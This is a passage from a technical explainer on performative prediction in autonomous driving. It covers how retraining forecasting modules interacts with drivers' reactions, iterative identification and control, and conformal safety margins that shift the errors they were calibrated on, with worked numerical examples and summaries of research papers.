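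In the example with growing variance, ∇₂ is 3θ − 20 and ∇₁ is 1.5θ − 8.5. At the stable forecast of 6.67, ∇₂ is zero but ∇₁ is 1.5, so a slightly lower forecast would reduce the performative risk. Retraining cannot find this improvement, because a lower forecast fits the existing recordings worse. At 6.33, ∇₂ is −1 and ∇₁ is 1, so they cancel.

The split also explains why the engineers cannot correct the traffic speed by adding it to the training loss. The forecast's effect on traffic speed is entirely in ∇₁. If they add (y − 8)² to the loss with a large weight, the new term is the same for every module they could fit, because the speeds in the recordings are fixed. Retraining therefore returns the same forecasts as before.

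### How far apart the stable and optimal modules can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two modules are close together when the feedback is weak. Let L_z be the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and the distribution map has sensitivity ε, every stable module and every optimal module satisfy

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The proof compares three risks. Write d for the distance between the two modules.

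1. The optimal module has the lowest performative risk, so DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS).
2. The stable module is the best fit to its own data. By strong convexity, the optimal module does worse on those data by at least (γ/2)d², so DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) ≥ DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) + (γ/2)d².
3. Now evaluate the optimal module on both sets of data. The sets are at most εd apart in earth mover's distance, so DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) + L_zεd.

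Together these give (γ/2)d² ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound d ≤ 2L_zε/γ. The same inequalities show that the stable module's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most L_zεd, and so by at most 2(L_zε)²/γ. This is smaller than the bound Perdomo and colleagues state, 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_θ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the parameters.

The bound on the distance between the stable and optimal forecasts can be very loose. For the merging car with the loss ½(y − θ)² and speeds and forecasts between 0 and 15 m/s, L_z is 15 and γ is 1. With constant spread and q = −0.5, the bound is 15 m/s, the whole range of forecasts, although the stable and optimal forecasts are identical. The bound guarantees a distance of less than 1 m/s only if ε is below 0.033.

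The bound also concerns only the training loss. It does not limit how far the stable module can be from the module with the lowest control cost, because that cost depends on a quantity that the training loss leaves out.

### Retraining that ends at the worst module

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where retraining converges to the module with the highest performative risk. The data consist of a single point, z = εθ, and the loss is

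ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Retraining on the data that θ produces gives (εβ/γ)θ, so repeated retraining converges to 0 whenever ε is below γ/β, as the convergence theorem guarantees. But the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². If ε is above γ/(2β), the coefficient of θ² is negative, so the stable module at 0 has the highest risk.

Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ lie between −10 and 10. The performative risk is −0.25θ². (The loss can be negative because adding a constant would not change the ranking.) Suppose the engineers start with the best module, θ = 10, which has a risk of −25. A module with θ = 7.5 would have a risk of −28.1 on the data that the first module produces, so they deploy it instead. The data then shift, and the risk rises to −14.1. The next update also looks like an improvement on the current data, but it raises the risk to −7.9. With further updates, the risk approaches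 0.

At every θ in this example, the gradient term that retraining omits is three times as large as the term it uses and has the opposite sign.

This result is consistent with the distance bound because L_z depends on the range of the parameters. In the example, L_z is 10, so the bound allows a distance of 15. The actual distance is 10, the furthest that any allowed module can be from 0. Widening the range increases both L_z and the distance, so the stable module's excess risk can be arbitrarily large.

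Adding ½z² to the loss in this example gives the ordinary squared error ½(z − θ)². The new term depends only on the data, so every round of retraining gives the same module as before. But the performative risk becomes ½(0.25θ)², which is lowest at 0. The same sequence of modules therefore ends at the worst point under the original loss and the best point under the new one, so engineers cannot tell which case they are in by watching only the retraining.

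Miller and colleagues also show when a search for the optimum cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Their main condition, mixture dominance, requires that any fixed module have no higher expected loss on the data produced by deploying a weighted average of two parameter settings than on a mixture, in the same proportions, of the data each setting produces. If the loss also meets the conditions of the convergence theorem, the performative risk is convex for ε up to γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. For some maps the risk is convex however strong the feedback is. In the merging example with constant spread, for instance, it is a parabola in θ for every q other than 1.

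### How to search for the optimum

The most direct approach is to learn the distribution map and then minimize the performative risk it implies. The engineers deploy several different forecasts, fit a formula such as 10 − 0.5θ to the mean speeds and another to the variances, and calculate the best forecast from the two formulas. For maps in which the parameters shift the data linearly, Miller and colleagues prove that this two-stage method needs far fewer samples than general methods that only compare measured losses. Control engineers call this approach certainty equivalence, because they design the controller as if the estimated model were true. But an error in either formula leads to an error in the calculated optimum, especially if the best forecast lies outside the range the engineers have tried.

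Engineers can also keep retraining in small steps and add an estimate of the missing gradient term. If D(θ) has a probability density p_θ(z) that changes smoothly with θ, the missing term is

∇₁DPR(θ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)·∇ log p_θ(z)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The formula gives weight to outcomes that become more likely as θ rises, so the estimate is large when those outcomes have a high loss. It only requires estimating how the density changes near the current module, which the engineers can do from recent deployments. The two-part update of He and colleagues works similarly for systems that take time to settle.

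One method that needs no model is to deploy slightly different modules and move towards the one with the lower measured loss. Miller and colleagues note that such methods find the optimum in polynomial time when the risk is convex, but usually converge slowly. The example with growing variance has only one parameter, whereas a network has millions. In that example, forecasts of 6.17 and 7.17 m/s have performative risks of 9.8 and 11.3. If speeds are normally distributed, the engineers would still need about 1,800 merges with each forecast before the difference reached three standard errors.

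Accounting for the parameters' effect on later states does not always help. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) trains a predictor of the automated car's own path on situations that its earlier predictions led to. It blocks the gradient through the car's movement from one state to the next so that the predictor does not adapt to the replanning rate used in training. The paper reports that blocking this gradient helps, which suggests that omitting a gradient term may be safer than including one that holds only for the training set-up.

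### What exploration costs on a physical system

Exploration is riskier in a car than on a website. A website can show an experimental ranking to some users and withdraw it an hour later, but a car's engineers can explore only by using worse forecasts to steer real vehicles.

The merging example with a constant standard deviation of 2 m/s shows the trade-off. Suppose the engineers want to estimate the response, −0.5, to within about 0.06. They could deploy forecasts 2.5 m/s above and below the stable one and record 100 merges with each, or deploy forecasts 0.5 m/s above and below it and record 2,500 merges with each. The total extra squared error is about 2,800 (m/s)² either way, because the wide experiment has 200 merges with a mean error of 3.75 m/s and the narrow one has 5,000 with a mean error of 0.75 m/s.

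These are equally bad by squared error, but a planner may have enough margin for an error of 0.75 m/s and not for one of 3.75 m/s. On a physical system, the narrow experiment is therefore usually preferable, even though it takes 25 times as many merges. Each deployment also has to run until other drivers have adapted, or the engineers will underestimate the response.

Exploring in a simulator would be safe, but it again requires simulated drivers who react as real ones do.

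### Why it is better to change the planner

Deploying the forecast of 4 m/s would give the desired traffic speed, but the forecast would be too low. An approaching car 40 m away and travelling at 8 m/s arrives in 5 seconds, while the forecast implies 10, so an emergency braking system that uses the same forecast may react too late. Engineers who calibrate a safety margin on past forecast errors would have to enlarge it to cover the deliberate bias. The next retraining would also remove the bias, because the best fit to the new recordings is 8 m/s. Further retraining would move the forecast to 6, 7 and 6.5 m/s, and it would settle at 6.67 m/s again.

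The engineers can avoid this by changing how the planner uses the forecast. They can make the planner respond half as strongly, which changes the mean speed to 10 − 0.25θ and the stable forecast to 10/1.25 = 8 m/s. The module is then accurate, the traffic moves at the desired speed, and retraining settles faster. Alternatively, they can leave the response as it is and have the planner subtract 4 m/s from the forecast before choosing a manoeuvre. The mean speed is then 12 − 0.5θ, and the stable forecast is again 8 m/s. This applies the same bias as the false forecast, but as an explicit setting in the planner, so other parts of the car still receive the true speed.

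Changing the planner also puts the objective in the component that makes the decision. If the authority later wants 9 m/s, the engineers change a setting and retrain the module. If they had trained the bias into the module instead, they would have to find a new false forecast for the new speed and again after every update to the planner.

This remedy still requires some exploration, because the engineers need to know roughly how drivers respond to choose the setting, but they explore only one or two planner settings instead of a network's weights. Changing the planner also changes the distribution map, so they have to retrain the module and check again that both the fast and the slow loop are stable. If another company supplies the planner, they may have no way to change it.

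### An earlier version of the problem in control engineering

Control engineers faced the same problem in the 1990s. They often had no exact model of the plant (the machine or process they wanted to control), so they alternated between fitting a model to data recorded with the current controller and designing a new controller for that model. Åström and Nilsson (1994), in *Analysis of a Scheme for Iterated Identification and Control*, treated this scheme as a recursion in the model's parameters and asked what its fixed points were and whether they were stable. A fixed point of such a scheme corresponds to a performatively stable module.

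Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995), in *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes*, showed that some schemes that alternate between identifying a model and designing a controller may not reach even a local minimum of the control cost when the model is simpler than the plant. However, they found that if there is no noise and the plant's output can match the desired output perfectly, the alternating scheme is essentially equivalent to minimizing the control cost directly.

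A heated room, with invented numbers, illustrates both findings. With u kilowatts of heating, the room is y = u + 1 degrees warmer than outside, and the extra degree comes from sunshine. The engineers want a difference of 3 degrees but also want to save energy, so the cost is (y − 3)² + u². The best setting is u = 1, with a cost of 2.

Their model leaves out the sunshine and assumes that y = mu. At u = 1 they measure 2 degrees, so they fit m = 2, and the best setting for that model is u = 1.2. Repeating the measurement and fit moves u to 1.26 and then to 1.28, where the procedure settles at a cost of 2.16. The final model predicts the temperature exactly at that setting. But it puts the effect of another kilowatt at 1.78 degrees instead of 1, and the design step relies on that effect. If energy is free, the error does no harm, because the procedure settles at u = 2, which gives exactly 3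 degrees and is the true optimum.

If the model included a constant for the sunshine and the engineers had data from at least two heating levels, they would find the best setting. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne (1996) studied this situation, in which the model family contains the true plant, in *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance*. The best controller then comes from data recorded while a controller is running. Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1998) later called the situation ideal but unrealistic. They reported industrial successes with simpler models, as well as examples where the alternating schemes diverged.

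Their own solution, **iterative feedback tuning**, drops the model and estimates the gradient of the control cost from experiments on the running plant. The difficulty is that this gradient depends on the unknown plant. They noticed that changing a controller setting has the same effect on the output as sending certain known signals through the closed loop, so the plant itself can do the calculation:

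1. The engineers run the plant with its normal reference signal (the desired path of the output) and record the output.
2. They subtract this output from the reference and run the plant again with the difference as the new reference.
3. They repeat the normal run, so that the disturbances in the gradient estimate are independent of those in the first recording.
4. They filter and combine the recordings to get an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and adjust the controller by one step.

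If the signals stay bounded and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the control cost converges to a local minimum. The chemical company Solvay used the method to tune controllers for furnaces and distillation columns, where it could not switch off the feedback for tests. Only the second run departs from normal operation, and the engineers can limit how much each step changes the controller.

The method would be harder to apply to a merging car. The basic theory assumes a linear plant that stays the same between runs, but drivers change their habits, and nobody can choose a reference signal for them.

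### Do more accurate forecasts lead to better driving?

Because forecast error and control cost are different, anyone choosing a predictor needs to know whether lower error leads to better control. Tran and colleagues described their 2023 study as the first thorough investigation of this question. They used SUMMIT, a simulator of dense urban traffic, and ran 50 scenarios for each predictor in each experiment. One planner, RVO, ignores uncertainty and picks a velocity that avoids the forecast paths. The other, DESPOT, accounts for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions. The safety part of the driving score measured how often the car came within 1 m of another road user.

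The published changes in correlation give rough values for the coefficients, if the total mismatch is the distance from a perfect correlation of −1. With RVO, the correlation between forecast error and driving score moves from about 0 on recordings to −0.77 during the drives. With DESPOT, it moves from +0.65 to −0.51. The positive value would mean that worse forecasts go with better driving, which the researchers reject as unrealistic. With only eight predictors, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only −0.77 does. The evidence that errors during the drive predict driving quality is therefore much stronger for RVO, the simple planner, than for DESPOT, the sophisticated one.

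Computing time also mattered. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, a predictor that assumes constant velocity scored 0.753 and the neural network LaneGCN scored 0.637. The constant-velocity forecasts took 0.001 seconds, while LaneGCN's took 0.024. When the simulator gave the planner 30 times as long, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742. A module with a low performative risk can still lead to bad driving if its forecasts arrive too late for the planner to use them well.

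The 2025 study by Bouzidi and colleagues helps to separate these effects because the other vehicles in its simulations could not react to the car. More accurate predictors still did not always lead to better driving. One of the smaller networks tested, MTR-Mini, has 86% fewer parameters than the original, and in some cases such reduced models drove as well as the full versions or better. Feedback through other drivers cannot explain this mismatch, so part of it must come from how the planner uses the forecasts or from the situations that the car's own motion leads to.

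The two studies disagree about temporal consistency, the degree to which successive forecasts agree with each other. Bouzidi and colleagues consider it critical, while Tran and colleagues found that it correlates only weakly with driving performance. The difference may be due to the planners, because Bouzidi and colleagues used planners that optimize a whole trajectory, a type that Tran and colleagues had left for future work. Such a planner may change its entire path when the forecast jumps.

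Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, found only a weak relationship between average forecast error and driving performance in 9,059 scenarios based on real traffic. They propose a score that combines forecast error with how widely the forecasts spread over possible manoeuvres. A neural network estimates the probability that a scene is critical, such as a busy junction, and the score shifts weight from error to spread as that probability rises. They report that this score correlates better with driving performance than forecast error does. However, their measure of spread does not check whether other cars ever take the additional paths. A predictor could raise its score in critical scenes by scattering its forecasts, which might make a cautious planner stop for cars that are not coming.

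Neither Tran and colleagues nor Bouzidi and colleagues retrained a predictor on the drives it had guided, so their results are about forecast error during use, not performative stability.

Even a closed-loop score can hide whether a planner favors progress or fewer infractions. *WorkIng* (2026) uses simulated highway work zones to test two planners that turn sensor data directly into a driving path. Their overall driving scores differ by only 0.02, but one drives more aggressively and gets further along its route, while the other commits proportionally fewer infractions. A test on recorded drives cannot reveal this difference, because the recording fixes how far the car travels along the route.

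## Safety margins that change the behaviour they were measured on

A planner that relies on a forecast usually keeps some extra distance in case the forecast is wrong. **Conformal prediction**, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues described in a 2005 book, uses past prediction errors to set a distance that covers the next error with a chosen probability. It works for any distribution of errors, but the next error must come from the same process as the past ones. Keeping the extra distance can break this requirement, because other drivers respond to it and their new behaviour may be easier or harder to forecast.

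### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a module forecasts where an approaching car will be in two seconds. In 19 recorded merges, again with invented numbers, the errors in metres were, in ascending order:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.7

To cover 90% of future errors, the engineers set the margin to the k-th smallest of K past errors, where k is 0.9(K + 1) rounded up. Here k is 18, which gives a margin of 1.9 m. The planner then treats every point within 1.9 m of the forecast position as possibly occupied.

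If the next error comes from the same process, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20 probability of landing in the lowest 18 places, where it is at most 1.9 m. With fewer than nine past errors, k would be larger than K, and only an infinite margin would satisfy the guarantee.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With only 19 errors, there is about an 8% chance that their margin covers less than 80% of future errors, but with 1,000 errors that chance is negligible.

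### How the margin undermines itself

The planner had no margin when the engineers recorded those 19 merges. Once it keeps 1.9 m away from the forecast position, it merges later and leaves larger gaps. Some drivers close the gap and others hesitate, and the module was not trained on either reaction. If every error grows by half as a result, the 1.9 m margin covers 15 of the 19 errors instead of 18.

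Let Q(r) be the 90% quantile of the errors when the planner uses a margin of r metres, and suppose that

Q(r) = 1.9 + 0.5r.

A margin r covers 90% of the errors it leads to only if r is at least Q(r), the 90th percentile of those errors. Here that requires a margin of at least 3.8 m. If the engineers recalibrate after every deployment, the margins are 1.9, 2.85, 3.33 and 3.56 m, approaching 3.8 m, and each is too small to cover 90% of the errors it leads to. The slope of Q has the same role as the retraining gain, even though nobody retrains the module.

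A wider margin can also make encounters calmer and forecasts better. If Q(r) = 1.9 − 0.5r, the first margin of 1.9 m is twice as wide as necessary once it is in use. Recalibration cuts it to 0.95 m, which is too narrow because the errors at that margin require 1.43 m. After further, smaller swings, the margin settles at 1.27 m.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit turn this repeated recalibration into an algorithm. Their planner uses model predictive control. It optimizes the next ten steps, carries out the first and plans again. Each of the ten steps has its own margin.

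1. The engineers deploy the planner with the current margins, which start at zero.
2. They record a new batch of encounters. For each encounter and each look-ahead step, they note the largest forecast error.
3. They calculate new margins from these errors by conformal prediction.
4. They move the margins a fraction γ of the way from the old values to the new ones.
5. They repeat the process until the margins change by less than a set tolerance.

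The fourth step is a partial update, which dampens the swings when the feedback is self-defeating.

The convergence theorem uses two constants. L_CP is the most that the calculated margin can change per unit of earth mover's distance between two distributions of encounters. L_MPC is the most that the distribution of encounters can move, measured by the same distance, per unit change in the margin. If L_MPC·L_CP is below 1, Banach's theorem gives a single stable distribution with a matching margin, and recalibration converges to both. The safety guarantee applies only at that distribution and margin, because until then each margin comes from encounters with an earlier version of the planner.

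In the simulations, two or three vehicles start on a circle and drive to roughly opposite points, with a recurrent neural network as the predictor. With two vehicles, only one used margins, and at most 15% of the other vehicle's positions were supposed to fall outside them. With three vehicles, all used margins, and the limit was 10%. A run succeeded if the vehicle under test reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred. Each method with margins used 1,000 calibration runs, which the repeated methods split into four rounds of 250.

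| Method | Collisions, two vehicles | Positions outside the margin, two vehicles | Success, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Positions outside the margin, three vehicles | Success, three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
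| Repeated calibration and retraining | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The same calibration produced margins that were far too wide in the test with two vehicles and far too narrow in the test with three. Some of the two-vehicle runs ended in deadlock. In the three-vehicle test, four times as many positions as intended fell outside the margins, but only 2.3% of runs led to a collision, because a wrong forecast is dangerous only when vehicles are close. The collision rate alone would therefore not have shown how badly coverage had failed.

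The paper's headline improvement in success rate of up to 9.6% is relative. It compares 97.0% with 88.5%, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. Achieving it required retraining the predictor in every round. With three vehicles, recalibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration, and it narrowly missed the 10% limit. When Binny and Dixit ran recalibration alone for more rounds, the margins began to change again, so they consider this fixed point unstable. The swings were larger for γ = 0.9 than for γ = 0.2, which would be consistent with strong, self-defeating feedback, although sampling noise from only 250 runs per round may also contribute. Retraining probably helped because the predictor could learn the new behaviour, but Binny and Dixit do not test this explanation separately.

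The intermediate rounds were unsafe. In the two-vehicle test without retraining, the collision rate fell from 42.5% to 0%, rose to 6.5%, then fell to 2.5% and 0.5%. In the three-vehicle test with retraining, 71% of positions fell outside the first set of margins. Engineers would therefore have to let this method settle in a simulator with realistic drivers before using it on the road.

### A small shift can move a quantile a long way

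The convergence theorem requires a finite L_CP, but under the earth mover's distance no finite value works for every distribution. Suppose that 90.1% of errors are 0 and 9.9% are 1 m, so the 90% quantile is 0. If 0.2% of all errors change from 0 to 1 m, only 89.9% are still 0, and the quantile jumps to 1 m. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions is 0.002 m, so L_CP would have to be at least 500. If the share of zero errors starts closer to 90%, a smaller change produces the same jump, so the ratio of the jump to the distance has no upper limit.

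Smooth distributions reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the density of errors near the quantile is at least f, a shift of w in earth mover's distance can move the quantile by on the order of √(w/f). For f = 0.1 per metre and w = 0.001 m, that is about 0.1 m, or 100 times w. This ratio grows as w shrinks.

Binny and Dixit cite earlier work on how quantiles respond to distribution shift and conclude that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That bound would hold for a stricter measure, the **Wasserstein-∞ distance**. In the picture of moving sand, this is the longest distance any grain has to travel, instead of the average. If no error changes by more than w, no quantile can change by more than w either. In the example above, the Wasserstein-∞ distance is 1 m, the same as the jump in the quantile.

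The stricter distance requires a stronger assumption about the planner, because L_MPC must now bound the change in every encounter. Suppose a margin 1 cm wider makes the planner pass behind another vehicle instead of in front of it in one encounter out of 500. That encounter changes completely even though the average encounter hardly changes, so the assumption fails for Wasserstein-∞, however small the change in the margin.

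Recalibration can still converge when these assumptions fail, as long as Q(r) changes by less than r does over the range of margins the engineers use. The theorem would support this conclusion if it assumed that property directly, but the two separate constants do not establish that property.

### Staying safe at every update

When wider margins cause larger errors, recalibrating from a margin of zero approaches the right margin from below. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with a margin wide enough to be safe and narrows it only as far as can be justified in advance.

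Their planner fixes its whole sequence of commands at the start of an episode, and one margin applies to the entire forecast path. Let q_j be the error quantile that the engineers measure while the planner uses the margin r_j. A new margin changes the commands, which change the paths of the other agents. If no path moves by more than κ metres per metre of change in the margin, the next margin is wide enough when

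r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + κ|r_{j+1} − r_j|.

The constant κ is the product of two bounds. The first limits how much the commands can change per metre of margin, and the second limits how far another agent's path can move per unit change in the commands. The second bound applies to every path, with the agents' random intentions held fixed, so it bounds the Wasserstein-∞ distance and avoids the problem with quantiles.

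When q_j is smaller than r_j, the narrowest margin that meets the condition is

r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j)/(1 + κ).

In the example with Q(r) = 1.9 + 0.5r, suppose κ = 0.5 and the initial margin is 8 m. The 90% quantile of the errors is then 5.9 m, so the next margin is (5.9 + 0.5 × 8)/1.5 = 6.6 m. At that margin, the quantile falls to 5.2 m. The next two margins are 5.67 and 5.04 m, with quantiles of 4.73 and 4.42 m. The margins approach 3.8 m from above, and each one covers at least 90% of the errors that occur when it is used.

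The safety guarantee therefore holds during adaptation as well as at the end. In each episode, if the planner can find a plan with the required margin, the engineers can be confident at level 1 − δ that the next plan will be safe with probability at least 1 − α. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1.

This confidence level applies to each episode separately. Over 20 episodes, the chances of a bad calibration could add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any confidence that all 20 calibrations are good. For 95% confidence that they all are, the engineers could set δ to 0.0025. By the paper's formula, this raises the minimum number of runs per episode from 150 to 300.

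The harder requirement is knowing κ before the first update. Nobody has a reliable upper limit on how far a pedestrian's path can change in response to a car. The bound can also grow quickly with the length of the plan. If a difference between two paths can grow by 5% per step, it can grow elevenfold over 50 steps. Some reactions have no finite bound, as when a pedestrian crosses in front of a car at 4.9 m/s but waits for one at 5 m/s. The paper offers a way to estimate the bounds from data, but a guarantee based on an estimate fails if the estimate is too low.

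The proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3 because it also covers updates that widen the margin and may overshoot. If the planner starts with too wide a margin and the quantiles are exact, any κ below 1 is enough, because the margin never drops below its stable value and each update multiplies the remaining distance to that value by at most 2κ/(1 + κ).

A simulation with a car and a pedestrian used a predictor designed to ignore the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The margin shrank from its safe maximum to about 0.78 length units, and coverage stayed at the 90% target. A version that recalibrated but left out the term with κ had almost no coverage in the early episodes. Presumably, the first errors were small because a distant car hardly affects a pedestrian, and the planner then drove close enough to push the pedestrian off the forecast path. Two methods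 that calibrated only once settled at a margin of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to almost nothing.

In a second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others. With κ = 0.6, the margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, while coverage stayed above 90%. No collisions occurred with any method, even those that ignored the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among agents that avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little. The simulation therefore shows that the method can safely reduce an overly wide margin, but it barely tests the method's protection against shift.

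### Margins for a team of robots

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the same principle to teams whose members all use margins. Robots of the same type, such as light drones or heavy drones, share one margin. Changing the margin of one type can affect the errors of another, so the condition for each type c accounts for the change in all of them:

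r_c ≥ q_c + κ_c · (distance between the new and old sets of margins).

The robots choose a set of margins that satisfies every condition and balances small margins against small changes. If no set satisfies every condition, they return to a conservative starting margin, which the engineers must know is safe.

One robot's mistake can disturb the others, so errors within a team are not independent. The method therefore reduces each mission to a single score per type. If five robots track a target and the engineers allow one of them to fail, the score is the fourth-smallest error. The number of independent data points is the number of missions, however many robots take part. Using a team score also weakens the guarantee for an individual robot. If the team meets its requirement with 90% probability, a robot picked at random is guaranteed only a 0.9 × 4/5 = 72% probability of staying within its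 margin.

The robots calculate the quantiles by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If they stop after a limited number of exchanges, the result may be too high but never too low, so the margin stays valid.

In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together. The error was the difference between the force a drone was supposed to apply and the force it applied. Cherenson and Panagou used the equations of the drones and their controller to derive a κ of 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones. When they ran the same missions under different margins, every change in the scores stayed below these bounds.

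Both margins started at 1.5 newtons. After five updates with 500 missions each, the margin was 0.159 newtons for the light drones but still 1.481 for the heavy ones. Coverage was 99.9% and 96.1%, against a target of 90%. The margins reduced the average peak position error from 10.5 to 7.7 cm, but slightly increased the typical error over a whole mission.

The guarantee again holds after every update. The bound on κ is much easier to trust here than for pedestrians, because the engineers designed every robot in the team. For a car among human drivers, engineers have no equations from which to derive the bound.

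### Perception in static scenes

Other drivers are the main difficulty in all of these examples, but a margin can also change the data in a building where nothing else moves, because a robot that keeps further from walls sees them from different positions. *Perceive with Confidence*, by Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025), addresses this case. According to Binny and Dixit, it makes the perception guarantee robust to shifts in the states that the robot visits, instead of adapting to them. The method needs a sampling-based safe planner, and its guarantee covers only static environments.

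This kind of robustness is possible because a static scene does not react to the robot. Suppose engineers calibrate a perception module in 19 rooms and score each room by the largest error from any position in it. A room's score then does not depend on the robot's route, so a new planner or a wider margin does not change it. However, the margin is based on the worst position in each room, even if the robot rarely goes there. The rooms where the robot later works must also resemble the calibration rooms.

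This approach needs no adaptation phase, and safety holds from the first deployment. If engineers retrain the perception module, its errors change and they have to calibrate again, but they can reuse the recordings from the same rooms if they did not train on them. When another driver is in the scene, the obstacle's own position depends on what the robot does, so taking the worst case over the robot's positions no longer covers every possibility.

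### Coverage once retraining has settled

The methods that give a guarantee at every update keep the forecasting module fixed. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) instead studies a module that engineers retrain until it is performatively stable. In the paper's model, the data depend on the module but not on the margin.

They measure the shift in total variation. If d(f, g) is the distance between two modules f and g, the sensitivity L satisfies

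TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L·d(f, g).

Total variation suits coverage because it limits the change in the probability of any event, including the event that the outcome falls within the margin. In the earlier example, the quantile that sets the margin jumped from 0 to 1 m, but the total variation distance was only 0.002. Keeping the old margin of 0 would have reduced the coverage only from 90.1% to 89.9%.

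Their central result concerns a module that is at most a distance e from the stable one. The engineers deploy this module, collect fresh data and calculate a margin with a target coverage of 1 − α. On the data that the stable module would produce, the margin then covers at least

1 − α − L·e.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α on data from the deployed module. Moving to the stable module's data changes the probability of coverage by at most L·e, so coverage there is at least 1 − α − L·e. For a target of 90%, L = 0.5 and e = 0.04, this lower bound is 88%.

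If the engineers stop retraining, they need only the first step. The fresh margin has 90% coverage on data from the running module, whatever the value of L, as long as the margin does not affect the data. When a planner uses the margin, the final calibration changes the data again, which is the problem Binny and Dixit set out to solve.

### What coverage at equilibrium costs

Self-fulfilling feedback makes the stable module's data harder to predict from a limited sample. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability a + Lθ when the module forecasts θ. The stable forecast is a/(1 − L), so if L is 0.9, an error of 0.01 in estimating a becomes an error of 0.1 in the stable forecast. To compensate, the engineers need an estimate of a that is 1/(1 − L) times as accurate. This takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. Mahrous and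 Di Pietro prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that gives informative predictions can do better in the worst case. With self-defeating feedback, the error is instead multiplied by 1/(1 + L), so it shrinks.

When L is 1 or more, no amount of data gives a guarantee that covers every environment. The proof compares two coins. Except near the limits of 0 and 1, one lands heads slightly more often than the module forecasts, say by 0.001, and the other less often by the same amount. Their stable forecasts are 0.999 and 0.001, so at equilibrium a useful prediction with 90% coverage must be "heads" for the first coin and "tails" for the second. But the coins behave almost identically under any single forecast, and for any number of flips, the difference can be made too small to tell them apart reliably. The only safe prediction is "heads or tails", which rules out neither outcome.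 A particular environment with L above 1 may still be easy to handle.

To reach equilibrium when L is below 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro propose retraining for several rounds, averaging the later versions and calibrating on fresh data from the average. The published condition for this to work, that Lβ/γ is below 1, is too weak in general. The convergence step in its derivation comes from a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, who measure shifts by earth mover's distance rather than total variation.

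In the merging example, suppose speeds are normally distributed with a mean of 10 − 1.2θ and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. A change of 1 m/s in the forecast then moves the distribution by at most 0.24 in total variation, so L is 0.24. For the loss ½(y − θ)², β and γ are both 1, so the condition holds, with L well below the threshold of 1. But retraining does not settle, because its gain is −1.2, which is greater than 1 in magnitude. Stating the forecast in km/h would also divide L by 3.6 without changing the loop. The threshold at L = 1 is meaningful when the forecast is a probability, as for the coins, because L and the retraining gain then have the same magnitude. For other forecasts, engineers would have to check the gain directly. The bound 1 − α − L·e is unaffected, because it does not depend on how the engineers arrived at the module.

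A variant for finite sets of candidate modules does not require the curvature conditions, but it may need up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data. Its proof includes no argument for the claim that retraining makes steady progress while the module is far from equilibrium.

The simulations support the estimated sample size when L is the retraining gain. For a normally distributed outcome with mean 0.3 + Lθ, bringing coverage within 2 percentage points of the target took close to 107/(1 − L)² + 97 samples, or about 200 without feedback and 1,300 for L = 0.7. In another simulation, which used credit records, the coverage of margins set on old data fell well below 90% as people changed their features more. Retraining and then recalibrating kept coverage near 90% but widened the margins.

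This guarantee applies only near the end of retraining, not to the versions that engineers deploy before then. It is also an average over all situations, as Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge. If a tenth of all merges take place at busy junctions, a margin could cover half of the outcomes there and 95% elsewhere and still meet a 90% target.

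## Measuring the feedback in a running system

Every guarantee so far depends on a constant, such as the retraining gain, the sensitivity ε, or the limit κ on how far other agents' paths can move. A car's engineers don't know these constants in advance and have to estimate them from deployments.

### The ratio of successive changes

If the response is linear and the engineers fully retrain the module in each round, each change in the module equals the previous change times the retraining gain. When the merging car's forecasts went from 10 to 5 to 7.5 m/s, the changes were −5 and 2.5 m/s, so the gain was −0.5. Hardt's formula for q relies on the same ratio. For a neural network, measuring changes in the predictions on a fixed set of recordings makes more sense than measuring changes in the weights.

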